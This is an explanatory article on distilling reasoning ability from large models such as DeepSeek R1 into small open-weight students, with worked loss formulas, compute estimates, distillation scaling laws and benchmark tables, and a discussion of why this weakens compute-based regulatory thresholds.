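# Distilling frontier capabilities into small open models below release thresholds

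## Distillation, training compute and release thresholds

Distillation is the training of one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper than the teacher, yet it can gain abilities beyond what would be expected from the computation used to train it. This is a problem for governments that classify AI models by training computation, because the student's total leaves out the computation used to train the teacher.

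In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a language model that writes out long step-by-step working (a reasoning trace) before it answers. The company also released six much smaller models that reason in the same style. According to the accompanying paper, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), these began as existing Qwen and Llama models from other developers, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). DeepSeek trained them further on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these were worked solutions from an intermediate version of R1, and the rest were general material such as writing and factual questions, some of it reused from an earlier DeepSeek model's training set. The small models went through this data two or three times, without the reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) that had taught R1 to reason. Even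 the smallest beat GPT-4o, a well-known OpenAI model of the time, on a competition mathematics test.

DeepSeek applied the distillation to Qwen and Llama base models, which their developers had already pretrained on an enormous quantity of text. It released the students as open-weight models, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and modify them. Nobody can recall such a model after its release, and DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that further fine-tuning of a public model could compromise its safety protections. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, reposted a comment that month that called the number of examples the most surprising part of the release. Because R1 itself was available, people could sample from it and convert any other model in the same way.

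### Matching probabilities and copying text

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, built the classic form of distillation on these probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit for token $i$, the probability is

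$$q_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution. Suppose a teacher has to continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is", and its vocabulary holds only three tokens:

| Next token | Teacher's logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 95.0% | 66.5% |
| Sydney | 3 | 4.7% | 24.5% |
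| Tuesday | 0 | 0.2% | 9.0% |

If a training question asks for the capital of Australia, the answer key contains only "Canberra". The teacher model also assigns probabilities to wrong answers, with Sydney far more likely than Tuesday. Hinton and colleagues argued that much of what a large model has learned lies in the relative probabilities of wrong answers. At the ordinary temperature, these probabilities are often too small to influence training, so distillation uses a higher temperature to soften the distribution.

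The student then minimizes a weighted sum of two losses. With $p$ for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's, $c$ for the correct token and $\lambda$ for a weight between 0 and 1 (the notation follows *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025)), the sum is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,T^2\Big[-\sum_i p_i(T)\,\log q_i(T)\Big] + (1-\lambda)\Big[-\log q_c(1)\Big]$$

The left-hand bracket rewards agreement with the softened teacher, and the right-hand bracket rewards the correct answer. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the correct answer. The gradients from the softened part shrink roughly as $1/T^2$, so the factor $T^2$ keeps the balance between the two brackets roughly the same when the temperature changes.

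Two students might both give Canberra a probability of 95.0%. The first also matches the teacher's probabilities for the other answers, while the second swaps those for Sydney and Tuesday. Both have a loss of 0.051 against the correct label, so training on ordinary labels would not expose the second student's error. Against the teacher's softened probabilities at $T = 3$, the first student's loss is 0.832, the lowest possible, and the second's is 0.987. Multiplied by $T^2 = 9$, the difference is about 1.4, and training will push the second student to correct the swap.

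Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when trained normally, but 74 when it also had to match the large network's softened outputs. In another experiment, they removed every image of a 3 from the smaller network's training examples. It still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they raised one number in the network that was too low for that digit. They chose the new value using test performance, which inflates the result, and recognizing digits is very different from working with language. Still, the experiment suggests that removing examples of an ability from a student's training data may not prevent the student from learning it.

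The other basic form of distillation needs only the teacher's text output. The teacher answers a large number of prompts, and the developer trains the student to reproduce the answers token by token. This method, which DeepSeek used, is supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data, meaning data that a model wrote. The text shows which token the teacher picked but not the probabilities it gave to the others. Estimating those probabilities from text takes many samples, whereas the teacher's full list shows them at once. A thousand samples from the teacher above would contain Canberra about 950 times, Sydney 47 times and Tuesday two or three times.

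Text has a compensating advantage because a developer can discard bad answers. DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem, kept only the correct ones and filtered out traces that mixed languages or were hard to read, so the student learned from answers that were better than its teacher's average. The examples were also long, averaging about 6,100 tokens in mathematics and 7,400 in code, and each token helps train the student to predict what to write next. By the paper's figures, the whole set contains roughly 4.3 billion tokens.

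Hinton's loss uses the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each step, which a developer can compute with the teacher's weights. Even when the teacher is open, the loss assumes that both models divide text into the same tokens, and models from different companies generally don't. Closed models' APIs usually return only text, though some add probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens. So a developer who wants to distill a closed model usually has to train on its text.

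Either method can fail. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) identifies several ways training can collapse, including noise in the teacher's smallest probabilities, errors by the teacher, and instability when a student learns from text unlike its own. On-policy distillation is meant to address this instability by having the student generate the answers and the teacher score them token by token. This again requires access to the teacher's probabilities.

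### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a processor widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. At that pace, a thousand A100s would need about a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure that European law uses. A real training run would take longer because processors run well below their rated speed in practice.

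Nobody needs to count operations one by one. The usual shortcut comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. During training the computer must then work backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and that costs about twice as much again. The sum is six operations per parameter per token:

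$$C \approx 6ND$$

with $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The formula ignores some costs, chiefly a part of the computation that grows with the length of the text. These matter less than one might fear. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the shortcut with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP against 4.06 × 10²⁵, a gap of about 6%.

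R1's own base model makes a good example. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any given token, in this case 37 billion. Only those count. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Mistakenly counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and put the model above the European threshold. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about a fifth of R1's compute went into the later training that made it a reasoning model. Including that share raises the correct total to only about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

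R1 itself thus falls well below 10²⁵ FLOP. The January 2025 release shows how ability can pass from a large model to a small one, but it is not an example of a student staying below a threshold that its teacher had crossed.

### Why regulators count it

Regulators are interested in training compute because it correlates with capability. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls smoothly as training compute rises. Their fit predicts that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11% if the compute is used well. Models with lower loss tend to do better at useful tasks.

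Heim and Koessler make the fullest general case for thresholds based on training compute. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, since it has to choose the model's size and the amount of data in advance, and runs that cost millions of dollars require planning. Outsiders can check the figure, because a cloud provider knows how much hardware a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs. Training also costs more as compute increases. Heim and Koessler estimate about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for one of 10²⁶, so a high threshold mostly exempts small firms and universities. They also consider compute hard to game. A developer might lower a benchmark score without making its model much weaker, but with a given design and training method, using less compute produces a less capable model.

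They call compute a very crude proxy for risk because compute correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk, and each of these links is loose. They conclude that a compute threshold should serve as an initial filter to pick out the models that deserve notification, testing and risk assessment, and that the results should determine which safeguards a model needs.

This division of labor is sensible, but distillation weakens the claim that compute is hard to game. That claim assumes that whoever wants a capability must pay for the compute, whereas a student model's developer can rely on compute that the teacher's developer has already paid for. Heim and Koessler discuss techniques that deliver more capability for less compute, but they treat these as natural progress over years, not as circumvention. That description fits distillation poorly because, although most people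 use it simply to get a cheaper model, a developer can also use it now, deliberately, to stay below a specific threshold.

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and partly because so many people fine-tune the same model that repeated measurement would be impractical. Yet they also cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Those estimates cover many techniques besides distillation, but a step that adds little compute can still greatly affect a model's capabilities. They propose fine-tuning a model as well as possible when testing it, to bring out its full abilities. This works for models above the compute threshold, but a small student model below it is never tested.

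Erben and colleagues also warn that if developers kept reusing old base models and improving them with small amounts of further training, capabilities could advance while total compute barely rose, and compute thresholds would stop working as a preventive tool. They cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a test of school mathematics from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the model's original training compute. They caution that small models seem to lack the flexibility of large ones across different subjects, and in 2025 they saw no sign that thresholds were failing more widely, citing the continued growth of the largest training runs. That growth shows how much compute leading developers use, but it has little bearing on how capable a student model trained from one of theirs with little compute can become.

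### Thresholds for duties and thresholds for release

A release threshold is a measured level above which a model is no longer eligible for open release or its developer takes on extra duties. Most existing compute thresholds only impose duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. None of these duties forbids publishing the weights, although the duty to mitigate risks could weigh against it in a particular case. The 2023 US executive order on AI required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on their safety testing, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Rules that prohibit open release above a compute threshold are still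 mostly proposals.

If a threshold triggers duties, a distilled model below it escapes the evaluation that might have revealed what it can do. Other rules bar open release above the threshold, so they allow the distilled model to be released openly, which is hard to reverse once people have copied the weights.

Regulators could look beyond the compute used to train the student. A teacher-compute rule would classify a student partly by the compute used to train its teacher, while a student-capability test would classify it by what it can do when tested, regardless of its teacher. DeepSeek's six students share a teacher, so they would have the same teacher compute even though the strongest is far more capable than the weakest. A test can tell them apart, but only after they have been trained, which removes the early warning that made compute attractive. Regulators still need to decide whether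 a student's training compute, its teacher's compute or its tested capability should determine whether it is eligible for open release, and whether any one of these is enough alone.

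## Theory: what scaling laws predict about learning from a teacher

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it. Kaplan and colleagues' laws cover ordinary training, in which a model learns directly from text and its loss depends on its size and the amount of training data. When a student model is distilled from a teacher, its loss also depends on the teacher.

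In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted the first scaling law that includes the teacher. The team, mostly at Apple, trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on between a few billion and 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students started from scratch and learned only from the teacher's full list of next-token probabilities, so the correct answer had zero weight in Hinton's weighted sum. The team kept the temperature at 1 because higher settings gave worse students.

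### The law

In one set of experiments, the researchers kept six teachers fixed and varied the size of the students and the amount of data. In another, they kept the students fixed and varied the teachers' size and training data within a fixed compute budget. They found that a teacher's size and data affect the student only through the teacher's own loss. So a small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly produce equally good students if the two teachers predict text equally well.

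The distillation law builds on a law for ordinary training:

$$L = E + R^{\gamma}, \qquad R = A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}$$

$N$ and $D$ are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can fully predict text. The fit to 73 runs gave $E = 1.220$, $A = 3355$, $B = 18186$, $\alpha = 0.408$, $\beta = 0.431$ and $\gamma = 0.452$. For a distilled student, the formula is

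$$L_S = L_T + L_T^{-c_0}\,K\,R_S^{\gamma'}$$

where

$$R_S = A' N_S^{-\alpha'} + B' D_S^{-\beta'} \quad\text{and}\quad K = \Big[1 + \big(L_T/(d_1 \tilde L_S)\big)^{1/f_1}\Big]^{-c_1 f_1}$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| $L_S$, $L_T$ | Losses of the student and the teacher | |
| $N_S$, $D_S$ | Student's parameters and distillation tokens | |
| $\tilde L_S$ | Loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on $D_S$ tokens | |
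| $c_0$ | How fast the student falls behind as the teacher improves | 2.549 |
| $d_1$ | Ratio of $L_T$ to $\tilde L_S$ around which the curve changes shape | 1.315 |
| $f_1$, $c_1$ | How gradual and how large that change is | 0.090, 522.6 |
| $A'$, $B'$, $\alpha'$, $\beta'$, $\gamma'$ | How the shortfall shrinks with student size and data | 2243, 24181, 0.321, 0.637, 0.764 |

The student's loss is therefore the teacher's loss, $L_T$, plus a shortfall, which is the product that follows it in the formula. A larger student or more distillation tokens make the shortfall smaller. A better teacher lowers $L_T$ but raises the shortfall, because its predictions are harder to imitate. The formula matched the results of 697 runs to within about 1%. However, its shortfall is always positive, which implies that a student can never beat its teacher, and some of the larger students in the experiments did.

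For example, the first formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for a teacher with 3.87 billion parameters trained on 512 billion tokens. A student with 1.82 billion parameters, trained in the ordinary way on 36.4 billion tokens, would reach 2.25. If it learns from the teacher on the same number of tokens, the second formula predicts 2.18. To reach 2.18 by ordinary training, the student would need about 82 billion tokens, more than twice as many.

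### The compute bill

Whether distillation saves compute depends on which costs count. Busbridge and colleagues write the total as

$$\text{FLOP} \approx 3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T)\left(\delta^{\text{Lgt}} D_S + \delta^{\text{Pre}}\, 3D_T\right)$$

$F(N)$ is the number of operations that a model with $N$ parameters needs to process one token, and training takes about three times as many. The first term is the compute for training the student. The second is for teacher inference, which means running the teacher over the student's tokens to obtain the teacher's probabilities. The last is for pretraining the teacher on $D_T$ tokens. Each $\delta$ is 1 if the compute it multiplies is counted and 0 if not. The usual approximation $F(N) \approx 2N$ is too low for models this small, so the researchers used a more exact count, which gives 4.28 billion operations per token for the example's student and 8.74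 billion for its teacher.

Reaching a loss of 2.18 by ordinary training would take the student about 1.05 × 10²¹ FLOP. With distillation, the bill for the same result is:

| Costs counted | Total FLOP | Multiple of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Student training only | 4.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.44 |
| Student training and teacher inference | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 0.75 |
| Student training and teacher pretraining | 1.39 × 10²² | 13.2 |
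| All three | 1.42 × 10²² | 13.5 |

If the teacher already exists, distillation saves a quarter of the compute, or more than half if someone has already stored the teacher's probabilities. If the developer must train the teacher first, distillation uses more than 13 times as much compute as ordinary training. The developer would have to distill about 50 students like this one to save as much compute as training the teacher used, unless the teacher also had other uses.

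A developer who had to train a teacher from scratch would choose one that takes less compute than the teacher in this example. Busbridge and colleagues searched for the best combination of teacher size, teacher data and student data at each compute budget. When the budget included the teacher's pretraining, ordinary training still produced a better student than distillation, except at very large budgets, where the two methods performed about equally. So distillation saves compute only by letting a second developer reuse a teacher that the first has already trained.

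### How much the teacher's quality matters

The same student can gain very different amounts from different teachers. In the next table, the student always has 1.82 billion parameters and trains on 36.4 billion tokens, and only the teacher's loss varies. The last column gives the compute that ordinary training would need to match the distilled student, divided by the compute used to train that student.

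| Teacher's loss | Student's predicted loss | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 2.31 | 0.5 |
| 2.2 | 2.25 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 2.18 | 2.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.17 | 2.7 |
| 1.7 | 2.16 | 3.3 |
| 1.5 | 2.18 | 2.5 |

A weak teacher leaves the student worse off than ordinary training would. When the experiments compared teachers from four compute budgets, only those with the largest, 10²¹ FLOP, produced a student of this size that beat its ordinarily trained counterpart. The last two rows extrapolate to teachers better than any Busbridge and colleagues trained, and with those teachers the benefit peaks and then declines.

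Past some point, a stronger teacher makes a worse student, a decline researchers call the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues observed it directly in their smaller students and proved that it occurs in a simple mathematical model. In the proof, the target is a weighted sum of basic patterns. The teacher can represent the first $m$ patterns and the student the first $n$, and the total size of each one's weights is capped. While $m$ is smaller than $n$, giving the teacher more patterns helps the student. Beyond that, the teacher uses part of its capped total on patterns the student can't represent and gives less weight to those the student can, and the student copies these weakened versions. In a small synthetic task, the student also eventually got worse when the researchers kept the teacher's size fixed and trained it on more data.

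The effect of the capacity gap is less clear when students learn from written reasoning. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion. Neither a teacher's size nor its reasoning score reliably predicted how much a student would improve.

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, argue that earlier experiments exaggerated how much the capacity gap matters in practice. Some had kept only the training examples that both the weak and the strong teacher solved, which removed the hard problems that only the strong teacher could teach. Others had not checked whether distillation helped at all. When Kajitsuka and colleagues added that check to an earlier mathematics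 experiment, most of the distilled students scored lower than they had before distillation. They then chose tasks with more room for improvement and trained on all the examples each teacher had solved. With a small and a large teacher, they saw signs of a capacity gap in eight of the eleven tasks where distillation helped. But when the teachers differed greatly in performance, the stronger one produced equal or better students. Most of these results come from single runs on small test sets, but they suggest that a developer with access to a much stronger teacher will usually gain by using it, though not in proportion to its strength.

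### Why the advantage fades with data

Distillation helps most when the student has relatively little data. If the example's student trains on 512 billion tokens instead of 36.4 billion, the law predicts a loss of about 2.08 with or without the teacher. At two trillion tokens, it predicts 2.04 for ordinary training and 2.06 for distillation. That difference is no larger than the law's typical error, and the prediction lies outside the tested range. But Busbridge and colleagues found the same pattern across student sizes: with enough data, ordinary training matches distillation and usually does better.

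This is because a teacher changes how quickly a student learns, but not what a network of its size can represent. With unlimited data, the first formula gives a loss of $E + (A/N^{\alpha})^{\gamma}$, or 1.99 for this student, and no teacher can lower it further. Ordinary training eventually reaches that loss, but distillation does so only with exactly the right teacher, because any other teacher passes on its own errors or is too hard to imitate.

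Developers often train small models on trillions of tokens, so the law predicts little benefit from distilling such a model throughout pretraining. This prediction does not apply to the DeepSeek students, because they had already finished pretraining and the teacher's traces gave them a kind of text that is scarce on the web.

### Reasoning traces

A separate line of theory asks how many examples a student needs when it sees a teacher's full reasoning and when it sees only final answers. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, study a teacher that writes $T$ tokens, each determined by the text before it, the last of which is the answer. If the student sees only answers, the number of examples it needs can grow in proportion to $T$ in the worst case. If it sees the whole trace, the number does not depend on $T$ at all. For an error rate of at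 most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, it needs no more than

$$\frac{c}{\epsilon}\left(\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples, where $c$ depends only on how varied the possible rules for choosing the next token are. One way to understand the result is that a trace shows the rule at work $T$ times, while an answer shows only the end of a long chain and leaves the student to work out the rest. *CoT Information* (2025) makes a related point by measuring how much better a learner can tell a correct rule from a wrong one after seeing the reasoning.

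These theorems are stated in terms of the number of examples, not compute, and longer traces take more compute to train on. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) report in *Scale or Reason?* that reasoning traces are 5 to 20 times longer than ordinary fine-tuning answers, so the same budget could train a larger student on short answers. When they matched compute, traces were worth using only on open-ended tasks and for students of at least 7 billion parameters.

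The proof by Hanneke and colleagues also assumes that the teacher never departs from the rule the student is trying to learn. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its teacher follows an ideal policy but replaces each step with noise with probability $\eta$. To match the ideal policy by copying the teacher's traces, a student needs a number of examples that grows roughly as $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, where $H$ is the number of steps. With a 1% chance of noise at each token and 6,100 tokens per trace, the average for DeepSeek's mathematics traces, only about one trace in 4 × 10²⁶ would contain no noise.

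On-policy distillation avoids this rapid growth because the teacher gives feedback on each step of the student's own text, so one bad step doesn't stop the student from learning from the others. The number of examples needed then grows with at most the square of the length. Sriraman and colleagues confirmed the advantage on modular addition and school mathematics, using deliberately noisy teachers. Copying works far better in practice than the worst case implies, since real models can recover from a mistake and developers can discard traces with wrong answers, as DeepSeek did.

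### Laws for on-policy distillation

The theory assumes that the teacher's feedback is equally good whatever the student has written. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, found that real teachers' feedback gets worse as the student's reasoning gets longer. The teacher's predictions become less confident and distinguish less sharply between good and bad next tokens, so its corrections weaken where long reasoning most needs them.

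Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, fitted a law that predicts mathematics accuracy instead of loss. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, trained the teachers by reinforcement learning on two sets of mathematics problems, and tried all 25 pairings of teacher and student size. Their law for a student's best score is

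$$1-G_S = 0.97\,N_S^{-0.30}\,N_T^{0.27}\,(1-G_T)^{0.95}$$

where $G_S$ and $G_T$ are the shares of test problems that the student and the teacher solve, and $N_S$ and $N_T$ are their sizes in billions of parameters. Halving the teacher's error rate nearly halves the student's. Of two teachers with equal scores, the smaller one is better. The law treats any teacher larger than the student as if it were the student's size, because larger teachers brought little further benefit and sometimes did harm. The smallest student reached 40.8% with the 3-billion-parameter teacher but only 37.7% with the 14-billion one. When Bao and colleagues left the largest models out of the fit, the law still predicted their results to within one percentage point. It covers one model family and one subject, with a single run for each pairing.

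A teacher's score can be a poor guide to how much a student will learn from it. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) compared teachers that had the same training recipe as the student with teachers that had received further training. The teachers with further training improved the student even on a set of training problems that they always got wrong, while those with the same recipe brought no real improvement even on problems they always got right. The student seems to learn a general way of reasoning more than a stock of correct answers, and nobody has a formula that predicts this transfer from the teacher's compute.

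### From loss to capability

Busbridge and colleagues' law predicts how well a student models web text. Their models scored close to chance on standard tests of school mathematics and general knowledge, so the experiments could not show how reasoning scales. Busbridge and colleagues also did not test students that learn from text the teacher writes, the method behind the DeepSeek models, though they expect their broader findings to carry over. Bao and colleagues' law is closer to the abilities regulators care about, but it covers only mathematics. None of these laws predicts hazardous skills, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and a small change in average loss could hide a large change in one narrow skill.

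Within those limits, the theory implies that a student's own training compute understates its capability whenever a good enough teacher has helped it, by an amount that depends on the teacher. In the example, the understatement ranged from nothing to about threefold for the same student trained with the same compute. A regulator therefore could not correct for distillation by multiplying every student's compute by a fixed number. Adding the teacher's compute would not work either, because teachers with equal compute can differ in loss, and a stronger teacher is sometimes less useful to a small student.

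## Training experiments: moving reasoning into small models

In 2023 the best evidence suggested that distillation moved little ability into small models. Developers had begun to fine-tune open models on conversations with ChatGPT, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA base models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons with ChatGPT, about 70 crowd workers rated about 70% of the best fine-tuned model's answers as equal or better.

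Contrary to the crowd workers' judgments, the students did no better than their base models on tests of general knowledge, trivia and programming, and more ChatGPT data didn't help. They had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. LLaMA wrote in an authoritative tone 57% of the time before this training and 98% afterward, and the crowd workers seem to have mistaken confidence for accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets its abilities mainly from pretraining, so open developers should build better base models instead of imitating closed models.

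One of their experiments fits that conclusion less well. They had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a trivia test, and trained students on those alone. The 13-billion-parameter student's score on the test rose from 20 to 27, closing almost two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT's 31. Training on the broad conversation data had lowered the score to 15. Some of the gain from the narrow data may come from familiarity with the test's format, since the researchers took their example questions from its validation set. The narrow result is still more relevant to a regulator worried about one hazardous skill.

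### The R1 recipe

DeepSeek's student models learned from long worked solutions to problems with checkable answers. To produce those solutions, DeepSeek first trained its large base model by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct final answers and a fixed format. The result, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and often mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore collected several thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions and used human annotators and another model to rewrite them in a readable style. It then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the rewritten solutions and ran reinforcement learning again. The resulting model generated the solutions used to train the students.

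DeepSeek kept only the correct solutions. Simple rules could check many of the answers, and for some others the company's general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the solution with a reference answer. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper breaks the finished dataset down by subject:

| Subject | Examples | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
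| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 |

Creating the dataset took about 5,000 Nvidia H800 GPU-hours, and DeepSeek puts the cost at $10,000. The two rounds of training behind R1-Zero and R1 took another 142,000 GPU-hours, not counting the base model's pretraining.

The students then trained on this text by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For a problem $x$ and a teacher's solution $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the student $\pi_S$ minimizes

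$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is everything the teacher wrote before token $t$. The loss is small when the student gives a high probability to each token the teacher chose. Each update used 64 examples, so one pass through the data took about 12,600 updates. The initial learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, ran from $10^{-4}$ for the smallest student to $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for the largest.

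DeepSeek tested the students on several benchmarks. AIME 2024 consists of 30 problems from an American competition for strong high school students, with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. MATH-500 has 500 easier competition problems. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, on which experts with doctorates in the subject scored 69.7%. All figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over repeated attempts:

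| Model | Base model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| 70B student | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| 32B student | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| 14B student | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| 8B student | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| 7B student | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
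| 1.5B student | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter student scores 91% as high as R1, and the smallest student scores 36% as high. Most of this difference disappears on MATH-500 because its problems have become too easy to separate good models.

Distillation transferred mathematics to the small models much better than science. The 7-billion-parameter student scored six times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but only matched it on GPQA Diamond. The smallest student scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A small model has less room for facts, which a chain of reasoning can't easily replace. The dataset also contained few science examples, so the table alone doesn't show whether the weaker science results come from a limit of small models or a gap in DeepSeek's training data.

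The base model matters too. The 70-billion-parameter student does slightly worse on AIME than the 32-billion-parameter one. DeepSeek trained R1 itself by fine-tuning its own large base model on the same 800,000 examples and then running a last round of reinforcement learning. The gap between R1 and its students therefore reflects that last round and the differences between base models.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

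High scores after distillation don't prove that the teacher was necessary. DeepSeek therefore applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of its 32-billion-parameter student. The model attempted each problem 16 times, and training made the successful attempts more likely. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, the attempt's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

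If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of sixteen attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all sixteen fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. A teacher's solution can help with such a problem, since the student doesn't have to find one first.

DeepSeek ran this on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 updates, with 512 attempts per update, or over five million attempts in total.

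| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Distillation outperformed reinforcement learning on every test, by 26 points on AIME. Both methods started from the same base model, which makes this comparison the strongest part of the paper's case for distillation. However, it doesn't control for data or compute, and it includes only one reinforcement learning recipe. The model trained with reinforcement learning roughly matched QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size from the Qwen developers, so DeepSeek's baseline was at least reasonable for its time.

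Reinforcement learning seems to work less reliably on smaller models. In early trials with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, DeepSeek saw no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. In a later trial, a mathematics model, Qwen2-Math-7B, reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for its developers' instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored much higher, at 55.5%, but it had a newer base model.

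*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) makes the same comparison with far less data. Its training set is R1's unfiltered answers to the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, including the roughly 15% that were wrong. The paper attributes distillation's advantage to more flexible reasoning.

Developers can combine distillation with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek found that applying reinforcement learning to its distilled models brought significant further gains, but it released the models without that step. Their published scores therefore understate what someone who downloads them could reach with more training, and a regulator that tested only the released versions would miss those potential gains.

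### How few examples are enough

Within weeks of R1's release, academic groups found that a much smaller dataset could transfer much of the reasoning ability. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace for each. They removed badly formatted questions, then every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. They drew 1,000 of the remaining 24,496 questions from across 50 subject areas, favoring those with long traces.

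Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100s, or about seven GPU hours. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The researchers then added a technique they call budget forcing. When the student is about to stop reasoning, the software blocks the marker that ends the trace and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the student to check its work. This raised the score to 56.7%, close to its teacher's 60.0%. Google had not released the teacher's weights, but the researchers needed only the text from its API.

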